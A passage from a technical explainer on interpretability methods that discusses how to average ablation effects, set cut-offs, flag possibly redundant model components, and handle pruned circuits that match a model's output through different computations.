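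0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003 nats

A component whose ablation raises the loss by 0.003 nats on every token has the same average as the rare component, although it has little effect on any prediction. A third of the rare component's average also comes from tokens on which it is inactive.

Researchers therefore often average only over activating inputs, which are the inputs or token positions on which the component counts as active. In the example, this average is 2 nats. It shows how much the component matters when the model uses it, while the average over all tokens shows how much worse the model would be at predicting text in general. If f is the fraction of tokens on which the component is active, then

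average over all tokens = f × (average where active) + (1 − f) × (average elsewhere)

Reporting f and both averages on the right lets readers answer either question.

The choice between averaging over all inputs and averaging over only activating inputs matters less for components that are often active. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the key subcomponent L1.Attn.k:329, which helps the model attend to recent tokens, is causally important on 99.8% of tokens, so the two averages are almost the same. L1.Attn.k:119, which responds to punctuation and other boundaries, is causally important on 16% of tokens. If removing it had no effect on the other 84%, the average effect over activating tokens would be about six times the average over all tokens.

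*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) adapts parameter decomposition to find only the subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs. It uses activating averages to compare a subcomponent's effect in the full model with its effect in the circuit. Both averages need to use the same inputs, because otherwise a difference between them could come from the text rather than from the switch between full model and circuit.

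### Rules for "active"

One rule chooses inputs by the size of the subcomponent's activation. For a subcomponent made of vectors U and V, Bushnaq and colleagues define this as the length of U times the dot product of V and the incoming activations. It measures how strongly the subcomponent responds, regardless of what later layers do with its output.

The rule for choosing inputs should use the absolute value of a subcomponent's activation. Reversing the signs of both U and V leaves their product unchanged, so a subcomponent can have a strongly negative activation exactly where it performs its function. This happens with one that responds to the first character of emoticons, and a rule that accepts only positive activations would miss it. However, Bushnaq and colleagues also saw hints that some subcomponents have two unrelated functions, one when the activation is positive and the other when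 it is negative. Using the absolute value would mix the two.

Another rule counts a subcomponent as active when its causal importance is above a cut-off. A subcomponent can have a large activation without being causally important. For example, the query subcomponent L1.Attn.q:308 has a large activation on most copula verbs (verbs such as "is" and "seems" that link a subject to a description), but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It has a large activation on "is" in both "the challenge is enormous" and "There is a theorem", but is causally important only in the second.

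The likely reason is that without an earlier "it" or "there", q:308 has no suitable key to match, so its large activation changes little.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 copula verbs follow one of these words, and that removing q:308 raises the loss by 0.5 nats on each of those 200 and by 0.01 on each of the other 800. The average increase is 0.11 nats under the activation rule and 0.5 under the causal importance rule. The 0.11 measures the subcomponent's effect on copula verbs in general, while the 0.5 measures its effect on phrases such as "there is".

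The rules can also agree, as they do for an MLP subcomponent that responds to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activations on the verbs "like" and "do" are 19.1 and 12.7, and its causal importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is only 2.9 and its causal importance is 0.

Researchers also look at top-activating examples, the texts on which a component responds most strongly or most often. To illustrate some of their subcomponents, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran 100 random inputs and showed the five on which each subcomponent was active most often. Such examples are useful for quickly guessing a component's role, but they are a poor basis for an average. If removing a component raises the loss by 2 nats on the strongest examples and by 0.1 on typical activating ones, an average over the strongest examples will be 20 times the typical effect.

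### Choosing a cut-off

Causal importance ranges from 0 to 1, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for how much is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues used a cut-off of 0 to get the loss of 2.94 nats mentioned earlier, and they also tried two higher cut-offs.

| Keep if causal importance is above | Validation loss (nats) | Increase over the original model's 2.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 |
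| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 |

Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 nats, so subcomponents with very low importances contribute little to overall performance. Including these low importances also makes a subcomponent's activating inputs harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model a set of texts that activate a subcomponent, plus one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did much better when they ignored importances below 0.1.

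These results make 0.1 a reasonable default cut-off for this model, but they do not show that it suits every subcomponent. The loss is an average over all text, so a rare subcomponent could be useful at an importance of 0.05 without visibly changing the loss. A higher cut-off will also tend to raise a component's activating average, because it drops the positions where the component matters least. Repeating the calculation at several cut-offs would show how much a result depends on the cut-off.

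### Where to remove it and where to measure

A component runs at every token position, and researchers can remove it at one position or at all of them. In the "< u , v" example, Bushnaq and colleagues removed layer 1's attention output subcomponents only at "v", which tests one step in the proposed circuit. Removing them at every position would also disturb the information stored at "<", "u" and the comma, which later layers may read. That broader removal is more relevant to what the model would lose without the component.

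The effect may also appear at a later token than the one that activates the component. L1.Attn.k:218 is active at "it" but helps a later verb attend back to that word, so in "it is", its main effect should be on the prediction after "is". A researcher who removed k:218 at "it" and scored only the prediction there could miss most of its effect. The same problem affects value subcomponents, which supply information to later positions.

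Averaging the effect over many later tokens dilutes it again. If removal raises the loss by 1.5 nats at one of the next 20 tokens and doesn't change it at the others, the average increase is 0.075 nats. Summing the effects gives 1.5 nats, but a sum also includes any small disturbances at other tokens. If the proposed mechanism predicts where the effect should appear, measuring it only there avoids both problems.

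### Turning many effects into one number

Suppose removing a component raises the loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 4.90 nats on five inputs that activate it. The mean increase is 1.00 and the median is 0.02. The mean better reflects the total increase in loss, while the median better reflects the effect on a typical input. When the effects are this uneven, neither is enough without a measure of spread.

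A mean can also hide opposite effects. For example, removing a head might lower the log-probability of the right answer by 1.5 nats on half the prompts and raise it by 1.4 nats on the other half. The mean drop is only 0.05 nats, so the head seems to have almost no effect, but removing it changes the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least four on every prompt. The mean absolute change, 1.45 nats, shows that the effect is large.

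KL divergence is never negative, so effects measured directly with it cannot cancel out. But Vigouroux and Sharkey use a difference between two divergences:

KL increase = KL(original ‖ background without c) − KL(original ‖ background)

When the background is the full model, the last term is 0 and the increase cannot be negative. The increase can be negative when the background is the circuit, as in the earlier example of a circuit that outperformed the model. If the increase is 1.2 nats on half the inputs and −1.1 nats on the rest, the average in-circuit effect is 0.05 nats. A component can therefore have a small average in-circuit effect even when its effects on individual inputs are large, because they cancel. Full-model effects cannot cancel in this way on this measure.

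Ratios cause further trouble when the denominator is small. Miller and colleagues found faithfulness scores of tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* offers an explanation. It measures unfaithfulness, the distance between a faithfulness score and 1. On one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one.

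The worst scores tended to occur where the full model's preference for the right answer barely changed between the normal and corrupted prompts. If that change is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, the gap is 0.20 but the unfaithfulness is 20. On another prompt, where the model's change is 4 and the circuit's is 3, the gap is five times larger but the unfaithfulness is 0.25. The paper concludes that most of this variation is harmless, because the raw gaps tended to be smaller on the prompts with the worst scores.

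Dividing one total by another avoids these extreme values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for 50 features in each of nine models. It removes either a feature's whole contribution or only the part perpendicular to the activations' main direction of variation. In GPT-2, the 50 separate effects total 4.834 nats for the whole contributions and 4.713 for the partial ones, a ratio of 97.5%. The ratio can exceed 100%, as it does in Gemma-2-9B (106.7%), because removing part of a contribution can do more damage than removing all of it.

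The remaining parts of the contributions, which lie along the main direction, have a combined effect of −0.027 nats in Pythia-160M. This total could mean either that all 50 effects are tiny or that larger positive and negative effects cancel.

Error bars should reflect how many activating inputs the sample contains. In the dilution example, 10,000 random tokens would include only about 10 on which the component is active. Chance could make that 4 or 16, which would move the average from 0.003 to about 0.002 or 0.004. Tokens from the same document are also related, since one web page may contain dozens of nearly identical phrases, so resampling whole documents estimates the uncertainty better than resampling tokens.

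### When the rule was trained on ablation effects

Averaging an ablation's effect over only the positions where a subcomponent is active gives a biased result if ablation also determines which positions count as active. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their causal-importance network to predict which subcomponents they could remove without changing the model's output. The network therefore marks a subcomponent as active where it predicts that removal would change the output. A large average effect at those positions partly confirms that the training worked, so it is weaker evidence about the subcomponent than it seems.

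Some of the bias can come from luck in the training text. Suppose removing a component raises the loss by 1 nat on half the positions and lowers it by 1 nat on the others, with no pattern. A rule that had memorised the positions where removal raises the loss would give an average increase of 1 nat on the training text and about 0 on new text.

Selecting components can cause the same problem as selecting positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* chose its 50 features because removing them did the most damage, then measured their effects on the same articles. If a feature made the top 50 partly by chance, its measured effect is inflated for the same reason, though the inflation should be small with enough text.

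Using held-out text, which wasn't used in training or selection, removes the bias due to luck but not all of the bias. If the network predicts ablation effects accurately, the positions it marks as positive in new text will again be the ones where removal matters.

An activating average can still be informative because it measures the size of the effect. The full-model effect may be small even on positives, because training removes many subcomponents together rather than one from an otherwise intact model. But a fairer test of a subcomponent's role would also include inputs chosen without using ablation results. For q:308, these could be all copula verbs or all positions with a large activation. Researchers can then check whether the effect is concentrated where the causal importances predict.

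### Inputs that should not change

Testing on non-activating inputs shows whether the component matters in places the rule doesn't cover, and whether removing it has side effects. Vigouroux and Sharkey show why testing only the target inputs is not enough. They decomposed a 12-layer model using two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". When they trained the decomposition on these prompts alone, it reproduced the right outputs, but removing any of its subcomponents badly disrupted the model's output on ordinary text.

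Their own method also trains on ordinary text, and it found much more specific subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents for either completion erased that completion but left predictions on other sequences almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01 nats. The two decompositions would have been hard to tell apart on the target prompts alone.

To check each subcomponent for side effects, Vigouroux and Sharkey measured the KL divergence on more than 100,000 tokens of general text, excluding sequences that contained the target prompts. They reported the 99th percentile as a "worst case". This is stricter than a mean or median, but it still ignores the highest 1% of effects. A component with a 2-nat effect on 1 token in 1,000 could score as low as 0.001 nats, because it would affect only about 100 tokens in a sample of 100,000, and the 99th percentile leaves out the top 1,000.

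Text that looks off-target may contain the target. Another subcomponent helps predict hyphens in CSS, the language that styles web pages. It also seemed to be active in HTML and Python, but only because those examples contained snippets of CSS.

Bushnaq and colleagues used two measures of side effects when they edited the emoticon subcomponent. They changed its output vector so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. They then compared the edited and original models on different sets of tokens:

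- *Surrounding KL* covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 after a token on which the subcomponent is causally important, in 50 held-out examples.
- *Global KL* covers tokens from the whole dataset on which the subcomponent is not causally important.

The choice between these measures changed which edit looked better. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA edits trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit on surrounding KL, the measure that matched their training, but worse on global KL. LoRA edits trained on 947 examples did better on both.

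Each measure can understate an edit's side effects. A transformer's prediction depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so a change at the emoticon cannot affect predictions at the 20 tokens before it. Including those tokens roughly halves the average for any disturbance that spreads from the emoticon. Global KL covers much more text, but it can dilute rare damage, just as an overall average dilutes the effect of a rare component. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits may have more side effects.

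### Do different inputs use the same circuit?

An average over a task's prompts describes a shared mechanism only if the prompts share one. Li and Subramani tested whether they do in five models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

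For each task, they ranked the model's components separately on each of 1,000 inputs and kept the top 10% as that input's circuit. The task circuit then consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of these. They used two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effect of patching from gradients. They then measured three things, using 200 held-out inputs for the ablations:

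- *Reuse* is the average share of an input's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.
- *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost by removing the task circuit instead of a random set of the same size and mix of components, divided by the model's original accuracy.
- *The specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

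| Parts and ranking method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across inputs but barely specific to their tasks. Circuits of neurons were fairly specific, but those for different inputs had few neurons in common.

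The high reuse is less impressive than it looks, at least for Gemma. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers among its 234 components, and the top 10% under EAP-IG consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, so any two such circuits must overlap heavily, whatever the task. Overlap, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, also depends on the ranking method. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, it averaged only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP on the same task, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

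Averaging over a task can leave out features that matter for individual prompts. Li and Subramani found 256 sparse-autoencoder features that appeared in at least half of Gemma-2-2B's circuits for indirect-object prompts. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from prompt to prompt.

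That reading is plausible, but the two removals differ in size. The top 10% for one prompt is roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, far more than 256. As with the largest loss in Mayner's tests, part of the damage may be general disruption, because losing all knowledge of the answer would raise the loss by at most about 12.5 nats with Gemma's vocabulary. Removing random sets of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

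Other studies also find that a model can use different mechanisms for different prompts within one task. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extracted a circuit from each indirect-object prompt separately. The circuits formed distinct clusters, which differed in the signals that heads received for identifying the right name. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, a circuit found on one sentence was patched in another to make plural verbs more likely, but this had the opposite effect.

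Circuits can change even when the new prompts come from the same source. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly resampled its datasets with replacement and searched for a circuit in each sample. The circuits' average overlap was 0.56. Some of this instability comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that a better way of scoring edges produced circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable. But larger samples and better scoring cannot turn two mechanisms into one, so the paper searches for circuits separately for each template.

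## Thresholds for flagging possibly redundant parts

If removing a component has a small effect in the full model but a large effect in the sparse circuit, the circuit may have left out a duplicate or backup of that component. To search for such components systematically, researchers have to set thresholds for small and large effects.

### The two-threshold rule

Take a component c from the circuit and average both of its effects over the same activating inputs. The rule flags c if

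average full-model effect < t₁ and average in-circuit effect > t₂

The rule flags a component as possibly redundant if it meets both conditions. The table below applies the rule to six invented components, with t₁ = 0.1 nats and t₂ = 0.2 nats.

| Component | Full-model effect | In-circuit effect | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 0.08 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.80 | No, full-model effect too large |
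| D | 0.04 | 0.15 | No, in-circuit effect too small |
| E | 0.60 | 0.70 | No, full-model effect too large |
| F | 0.001 | 0.010 | No, in-circuit effect too small |

Moving either cut-off changes the list:

| t₁ | t₂ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | A, B |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | A, B, C |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | A, B, D |

Only A is flagged every time. C's effect is almost seven times as large in the circuit as in the full model, compared with three times for B, so C is the stronger case in that respect. But C misses the first cut-off by 0.02 nats. Plotting both effects for every component shows near misses like this, which a list of flags leaves out.

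### The cut-offs in published work

Wang and colleagues drew an early plot of this kind in 2022. Each point represented a set of heads, and the axes showed the logit difference of the circuit and of the full model with that set removed. A point far from the diagonal meant that the circuit was incomplete, but they set no cut-off for this distance.

Vigouroux and Sharkey use the two-threshold rule in what they call a coarse test to check whether their decomposition misses duplicates. They plot the average KL increase for each subcomponent and highlight those below 0.1 nats in the full model and above 0.2 in the circuit. Training rewards the decomposition for using few subcomponents, so when two mechanisms do the same job, it may keep one and leave the other in an unanalysed remainder. Anyone who used the circuit to erase a fact from the model could therefore leave a working copy behind.

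Vigouroux and Sharkey give a reason for each condition, but none for the numbers 0.1 and 0.2. The full-model effect has to be near zero because a removal that severely disrupts the model produces divergences that can't be compared with those in the circuit. On the "numpy" prompt, for example, removals often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit. The in-circuit effect has to be measurable because otherwise the full model has nothing to compensate for. They accept that these conditions limit the test to a small fraction of the subcomponents.

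As a positive control, they built a toy model with known redundancy. It reads a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and must output the number. During training, they randomly switched off the output of each of its two attention layers, always leaving at least one on, so each layer learned to do the whole task. A final linear step has no duplicate. The rule flagged many attention subcomponents in this model, as it should. For the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts, the rule gave no sign of missing mechanisms, but it gave preliminary evidence of some for CSS code.

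The control shows that the rule can detect near-total redundancy. It provides less evidence about how often something other than redundancy triggers a flag, because a toy model with two interchangeable layers has few other possible triggers.

### Ways to set a cut-off

A fixed loss of log-probability, measured in nats, is the easiest cut-off to interpret. A loss of 0.1 nats lowers a token's probability by about 10%, and 0.2 nats by about 18%. But a loss of 0.1 nats may be trivial for one behaviour and most of the available effect for another. Setting the cut-off as a share of the total effect avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues, for example, applied a 1% floor to their minimality scores, or about 0.04 nats.

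Fixed cut-offs are more convincing when researchers choose them before seeing the results. *MJev-Spatial* (2026), which studies a model for spatial tasks such as pointing and counting, set its cut-offs in advance when looking for heads to discard. To qualify for removal, a head could change each benchmark score by at most 0.5 points, change at most 1% of predictions in each group of tasks, and contribute at most 1% of the total response. None of the 16 heads qualified, so the final model kept them all.

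A percentile threshold adapts to the model, but it flags components whether or not any are redundant. Suppose the rule flags components that are in both the lowest quarter of full-model effects and the highest quarter of in-circuit effects. If the two effects were unrelated, about one component in 16 would be flagged by chance. Percentiles are therefore better for choosing what to examine first than for estimating how much redundancy a model has.

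A ratio of the two effects captures the contrast directly, but it is unstable when the full-model effect is close to zero, as it is for the parts the rule is meant to flag. In the invented table, a cut-off of 5 would flag A, C and F, although F does almost nothing in either background. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, has a real example of this problem with a different ratio, which divides the interaction between attention heads and chosen MLP units by the sum of their separate effects. The largest ratio, 0.678, came from an interaction of only 0.122. In another model, an interaction of −1.806 gave a ratio of only −0.237 because the separate effects added up to 7.628. The paper therefore bases its conclusion on the undivided interaction. For flagging, a ratio is safer when combined with a minimum in-circuit effect.

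Removing components that should not matter gives a noise floor. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), removing 11 random neurons left the probability of the right token at 0.998 of its original value, so an arbitrary removal of that size lowers the probability by roughly 0.2%.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this idea into a statistical test for connections. They added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the circuit's score changed. They did this 10,000 times for each of two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for each of the others. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that its effect exceeds more than 90% of these random effects. By this standard, the indirect-object circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues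 could remove about 20% of its edges, and about 50% of the edges in a circuit that compares years, with little change in faithfulness.

The docstring circuit passed the same test, yet researchers could still remove a few of its edges without affecting its faithfulness. The random effects in that small model were all close to zero, so even a negligible effect stood out. A noise floor shows whether an effect is distinguishable from noise, but researchers still have to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

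A part should be flagged only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its full-model effect lies below t₁ and the lower end of the interval for its in-circuit effect lies above t₂. Failing to detect a full-model effect does not show that it is small, because a noisy average over ten activating inputs could miss a large effect. Component B would lose its flag if the interval around its full-model effect were 0.04 to 0.12.

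### The cut-off that builds the circuit

In-circuit effects depend on which components the circuit contains, so the cut-off for including components also affects which ones are flagged. A looser cut-off may admit a component's duplicate, and the component then loses its flag. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* chose this cut-off from a trade-off curve between circuit size and KL divergence. It built circuits at many settings, kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures, and filtered them further. A human reviewer then picked one setting for each model.

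*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* searches for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then classifies each edge by whether one or both searches find it. An edge found only by denoising matters when most other information is corrupted but not when the rest of the model is intact, so the paper assigns it to an OR gate. This way of identifying OR-gate edges is close to the two-threshold rule. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, and edges found by both add their effects.

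If the denoising search includes far more edges than the noising search, some additive edges appear only in the denoising circuit and look like OR edges. The paper reduces this error by giving the two circuits about the same number of edges. In the indirect-object circuit, the resulting OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which supports the classification.

### Testing many components at once

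The CSS decomposition by Vigouroux and Sharkey contains 1,638 subcomponents. If sampling error gave each one a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, about 16 would be flagged even if the circuit had no redundancy.

The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, each of the 1,638 tests would need a p-value below about 0.00003. This makes even one false flag unlikely, but it will miss many real cases. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, suits a first screening better. If 10% of the flags are false, the follow-up tests can remove them. No further correction is needed for requiring both conditions, since a component has to pass both tests and the weaker result determines whether it is flagged.

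These corrections account only for sampling error. A flag can be statistically significant for reasons unrelated to redundancy, so flagged parts need further testing.

### False positives

A flag can be misleading because the circuit omits a suppressor, as the earlier table of four combinations showed, or because the circuit is fragile. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that the residual stream was smaller in its pruned models than in the originals, so the final normalisation amplified what was left. Each remaining component then has more influence on the output than it had in the full model. Holding the normalisation at its original scale prevents this increase.

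The post also describes components whose role changed after pruning. One of them indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the original. Removing such a component could easily have a large effect in the circuit but a small one in the full model. This could happen even if nothing else in the full model duplicates the component's role, because the component has that role only in the circuit.

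A circuit that already differs from the model can produce flags through arithmetic alone. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. The CSS circuit's outputs are about 0.6 nats from the original model's on CSS code. Suppose removing a subcomponent causes a shift that would cost 0.02 nats in the full model. If it pushes the circuit further in the direction of its existing error, the new divergence is about

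(√0.6 + √0.02)² ≈ 0.84 nats

The in-circuit increase is therefore 0.24 nats, and the rule flags the subcomponent even though removing it shifts the logits equally in both backgrounds. The formula is only approximate at 0.6 nats, and a shift in another direction would produce a smaller increase or even a decrease. But the calculation shows that a cut-off of 0.2 is fairly easy to reach in this circuit. Comparing the circuit's output after the removal with its output before the removal avoids the problem.

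Off-distribution replacement values can also cause flags. Suppose a later component works only if it receives a steady input of at least 4, and c and three other components each supply 5. In the circuit, where the other three are set to zero, setting c to zero as well breaks the later component. In the full model, it still works because the others supply 15. The four components are interchangeable as sources of a constant, but they may carry quite different information. Mean ablation preserves the constant, so the flag disappears.

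### False negatives

The rule misses complete redundancy if the circuit keeps both copies of a mechanism, as in the earlier duplicate model, or two of three copies. A partially redundant component, such as C, often fails the first condition because its duplicate makes up for only some of the loss. The rule also can't flag a mechanism if the circuit omits every copy, because the circuit then has no copy to test.

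Redundancy spread over many components is especially hard to find by removing one component at a time. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using images that conflict with what the models have learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed the answer on many examples, and in 85.5% of these, removing any single head was not enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

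Removing these heads one at a time lowered the logit margin of the model's original answer by 0.2 to 1.7, even where the answer stayed the same. If the test is whether the answer changes, many small contributions can look redundant even if they are additive.

### Joint ablation as the confirming test

Researchers confirm a flag by removing the component and its suspected partner together from the full model and calculating the interaction, which is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses.

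| Relation between a and b | Loss from a | Loss from b | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Effects add | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* tested the effect of removing one or two edges leading to the same component in GPT-2 small. For AND gates, the second removal added little damage. For OR gates, a single removal did little damage. For additive edges, the second removal added substantially more damage.

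A positive interaction is the evidence that fits a duplicate or backup, as with the name movers and their backups in the indirect-object circuit.

Some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite sign, where the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* uses it this way because the two effects overlap. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), does too. It found that removing six heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of removing each one separately, which it interprets as heads compensating for one another. But six heads that are all needed would give a similar result, because removing any one would do as much damage as removing all six, for a ratio of 1/6, or about 0.17. A joint test therefore supports compensation only if the separate effects are small.

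A joint test can also fail to confirm real redundancy. With three interchangeable copies, removing any two has no effect. Testing every pair of the 1,638 CSS subcomponents would take about 1.3 million ablations, and every triple about 731 million, so researchers need a way to choose which subcomponents to remove together, such as conditional co-ablation. This is harder still with targeted decomposition, because the suspected duplicate is somewhere in the catch-all remainder. Removing the whole remainder recreates the in-circuit test, so researchers would first have to decompose the remainder to find the duplicate.

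### The bracket-closing pair

The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. This happened when Bushnaq and colleagues removed two MLP subcomponents, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3, in the "< u , v" example. Removing one lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

| Scale | Separate losses | Sum | Joint loss | Joint probability if the losses simply added |
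|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.389 and 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 | −0.146 |
| Log-probability | 1.242 and 0.811 | 2.053 | 2.476 | 0.070 |
| Log-odds | 1.862 and 1.325 | 3.187 | 3.221 | 0.048 |

The loss from ablating both subcomponents is smaller than the sum of their separate losses when measured in probability, as if they were two steps of one process, but larger when measured in log-probability. The losses come closest to adding up in log-odds, where addition predicts a joint probability of 0.048 and the actual value is 0.046.

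Measured in probability, the joint loss had to be smaller than the sum of the separate losses, because that sum exceeds the 0.547 that the model had to lose. Log-probability distorts the comparison in the other direction. While ">" has more than half of the probability, lowering its logit also lowers the softmax denominator, which offsets part of the loss. After one removal, ">" is much less likely, so the offset is smaller and the next removal reduces the log-probability more.

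Even the log-odds result doesn't prove that the two subcomponents work independently. The layer 2 subcomponent sends part of its signal through layer 3, which should make the joint loss smaller than the sum. Some backup between them would make it larger, and these two effects could cancel. The result also comes from a single prompt. A rule with t₁ = 0.1 wouldn't flag either subcomponent anyway, since each full-model effect is far above that.

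### Choosing the scale

Probability is the right scale for measuring practical consequences, such as how often the model will generate ">". Its limits at 0 and 1 make it a poor scale for testing interactions. Log-probability suits questions about predictive performance, because losses in log-probability are in the same units as cross-entropy and add up over a text.

Log-odds are better for testing whether two components contribute independently. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and apart from normalisation, the logits are a linear function of that stream. If two components only raise the logit of ">", their direct effects add exactly in log-odds. If they also change the logits of other tokens, as these two may do for ")", the logit difference between two specific tokens is a better measure because direct effects still add in it.

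Thresholds based on KL divergence need particular care because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. If removing each of two components shifts the logits equally and in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and roughly quadruples the divergence. The joint effect is then about twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the shifts in the logits only add.

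The choice of scale can change whether a test flags possible redundancy, even in a model built to be redundant, like Vigouroux and Sharkey's toy model. Suppose each attention layer adds 10 to the logit of the right number, and the other 15 tokens in the vocabulary have logits of 0.

| Layers running | Log-odds of the right number | Loss in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3 | 0.00 |
| One | 7.3 | 0.0007 |
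| Neither | −2.7 | 2.77 |

Removing either layer lowers the log-odds by exactly 10 whether or not the other layer is running, so the rule flags nothing. Removing one layer lowers the log-probability by 0.0007 nats in the full model and by 2.77 nats in a circuit without the other layer, so the rule clearly flags it. Both descriptions are correct. Someone who wants to erase the ability needs the log-probability result, because the model still gives the right answer with one layer gone. The log-odds result shows whether one layer responds to the loss of the other, and here it doesn't.

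## Small circuits that match the output but not the computation

Most small circuits now come from an automated search, which compares many combinations of ablations and keeps one that scores well. The resulting circuit can produce the right output through a different computation from the full model's.

### How a search can exploit cancellation

A pruning search gives each component a mask of 0 (removed) or 1 (kept). It looks for the smallest set of kept components whose loss on a task stays below a target. Removing a component can improve the output, so the search may remove some components because doing so lowers the loss.

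In a hypothetical model, five components each contribute to the log-odds of "he" over "she". The total should be positive after a man's name and negative after a woman's.

| What is running | After a man's name | After a woman's name | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B | +5 | +1 | 0.66 |
| C | −5 | −1 | 2.66 |
| D | −3 | −3 | 1.55 |
| E | +3 | +3 | 1.55 |
| Full model | +1 | −1 | 0.31 |
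| B and D | +2 | −2 | 0.13 |
| C and E | −2 | +2 | 2.13 |
| Full model without B and D | −1 | +1 | 1.31 |
| Full model without A | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the full model, B and C cancel, D and E cancel, and A alone determines the answer. But the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss of 0.15 nats consists of B and D. B pushes towards "he" after every name, but more strongly after a man's. D pushes towards "she" by a constant amount, so their total favours "he" after a man's name and "she" after a woman's. This circuit leaves out A, yet it gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the full model.

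The circuit also passes a necessity test, because removing B and D from the full model reverses the model's answers. Only removing A from the full model shows what the circuit lacks. A search could just as easily find a circuit for the opposite task, since C and E together give the wrong pronoun a probability of 0.88.

Five components allow only 32 circuits, but 1,000 components allow about 10³⁰¹, which gives a search far more ways to find a useful cancellation.

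### OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits

The best-known recent circuits of this kind come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI published in November 2025. A weight-sparse model is trained with most of its weights at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread one computation over many components.

The OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each component is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each nonzero weight is an edge between components.

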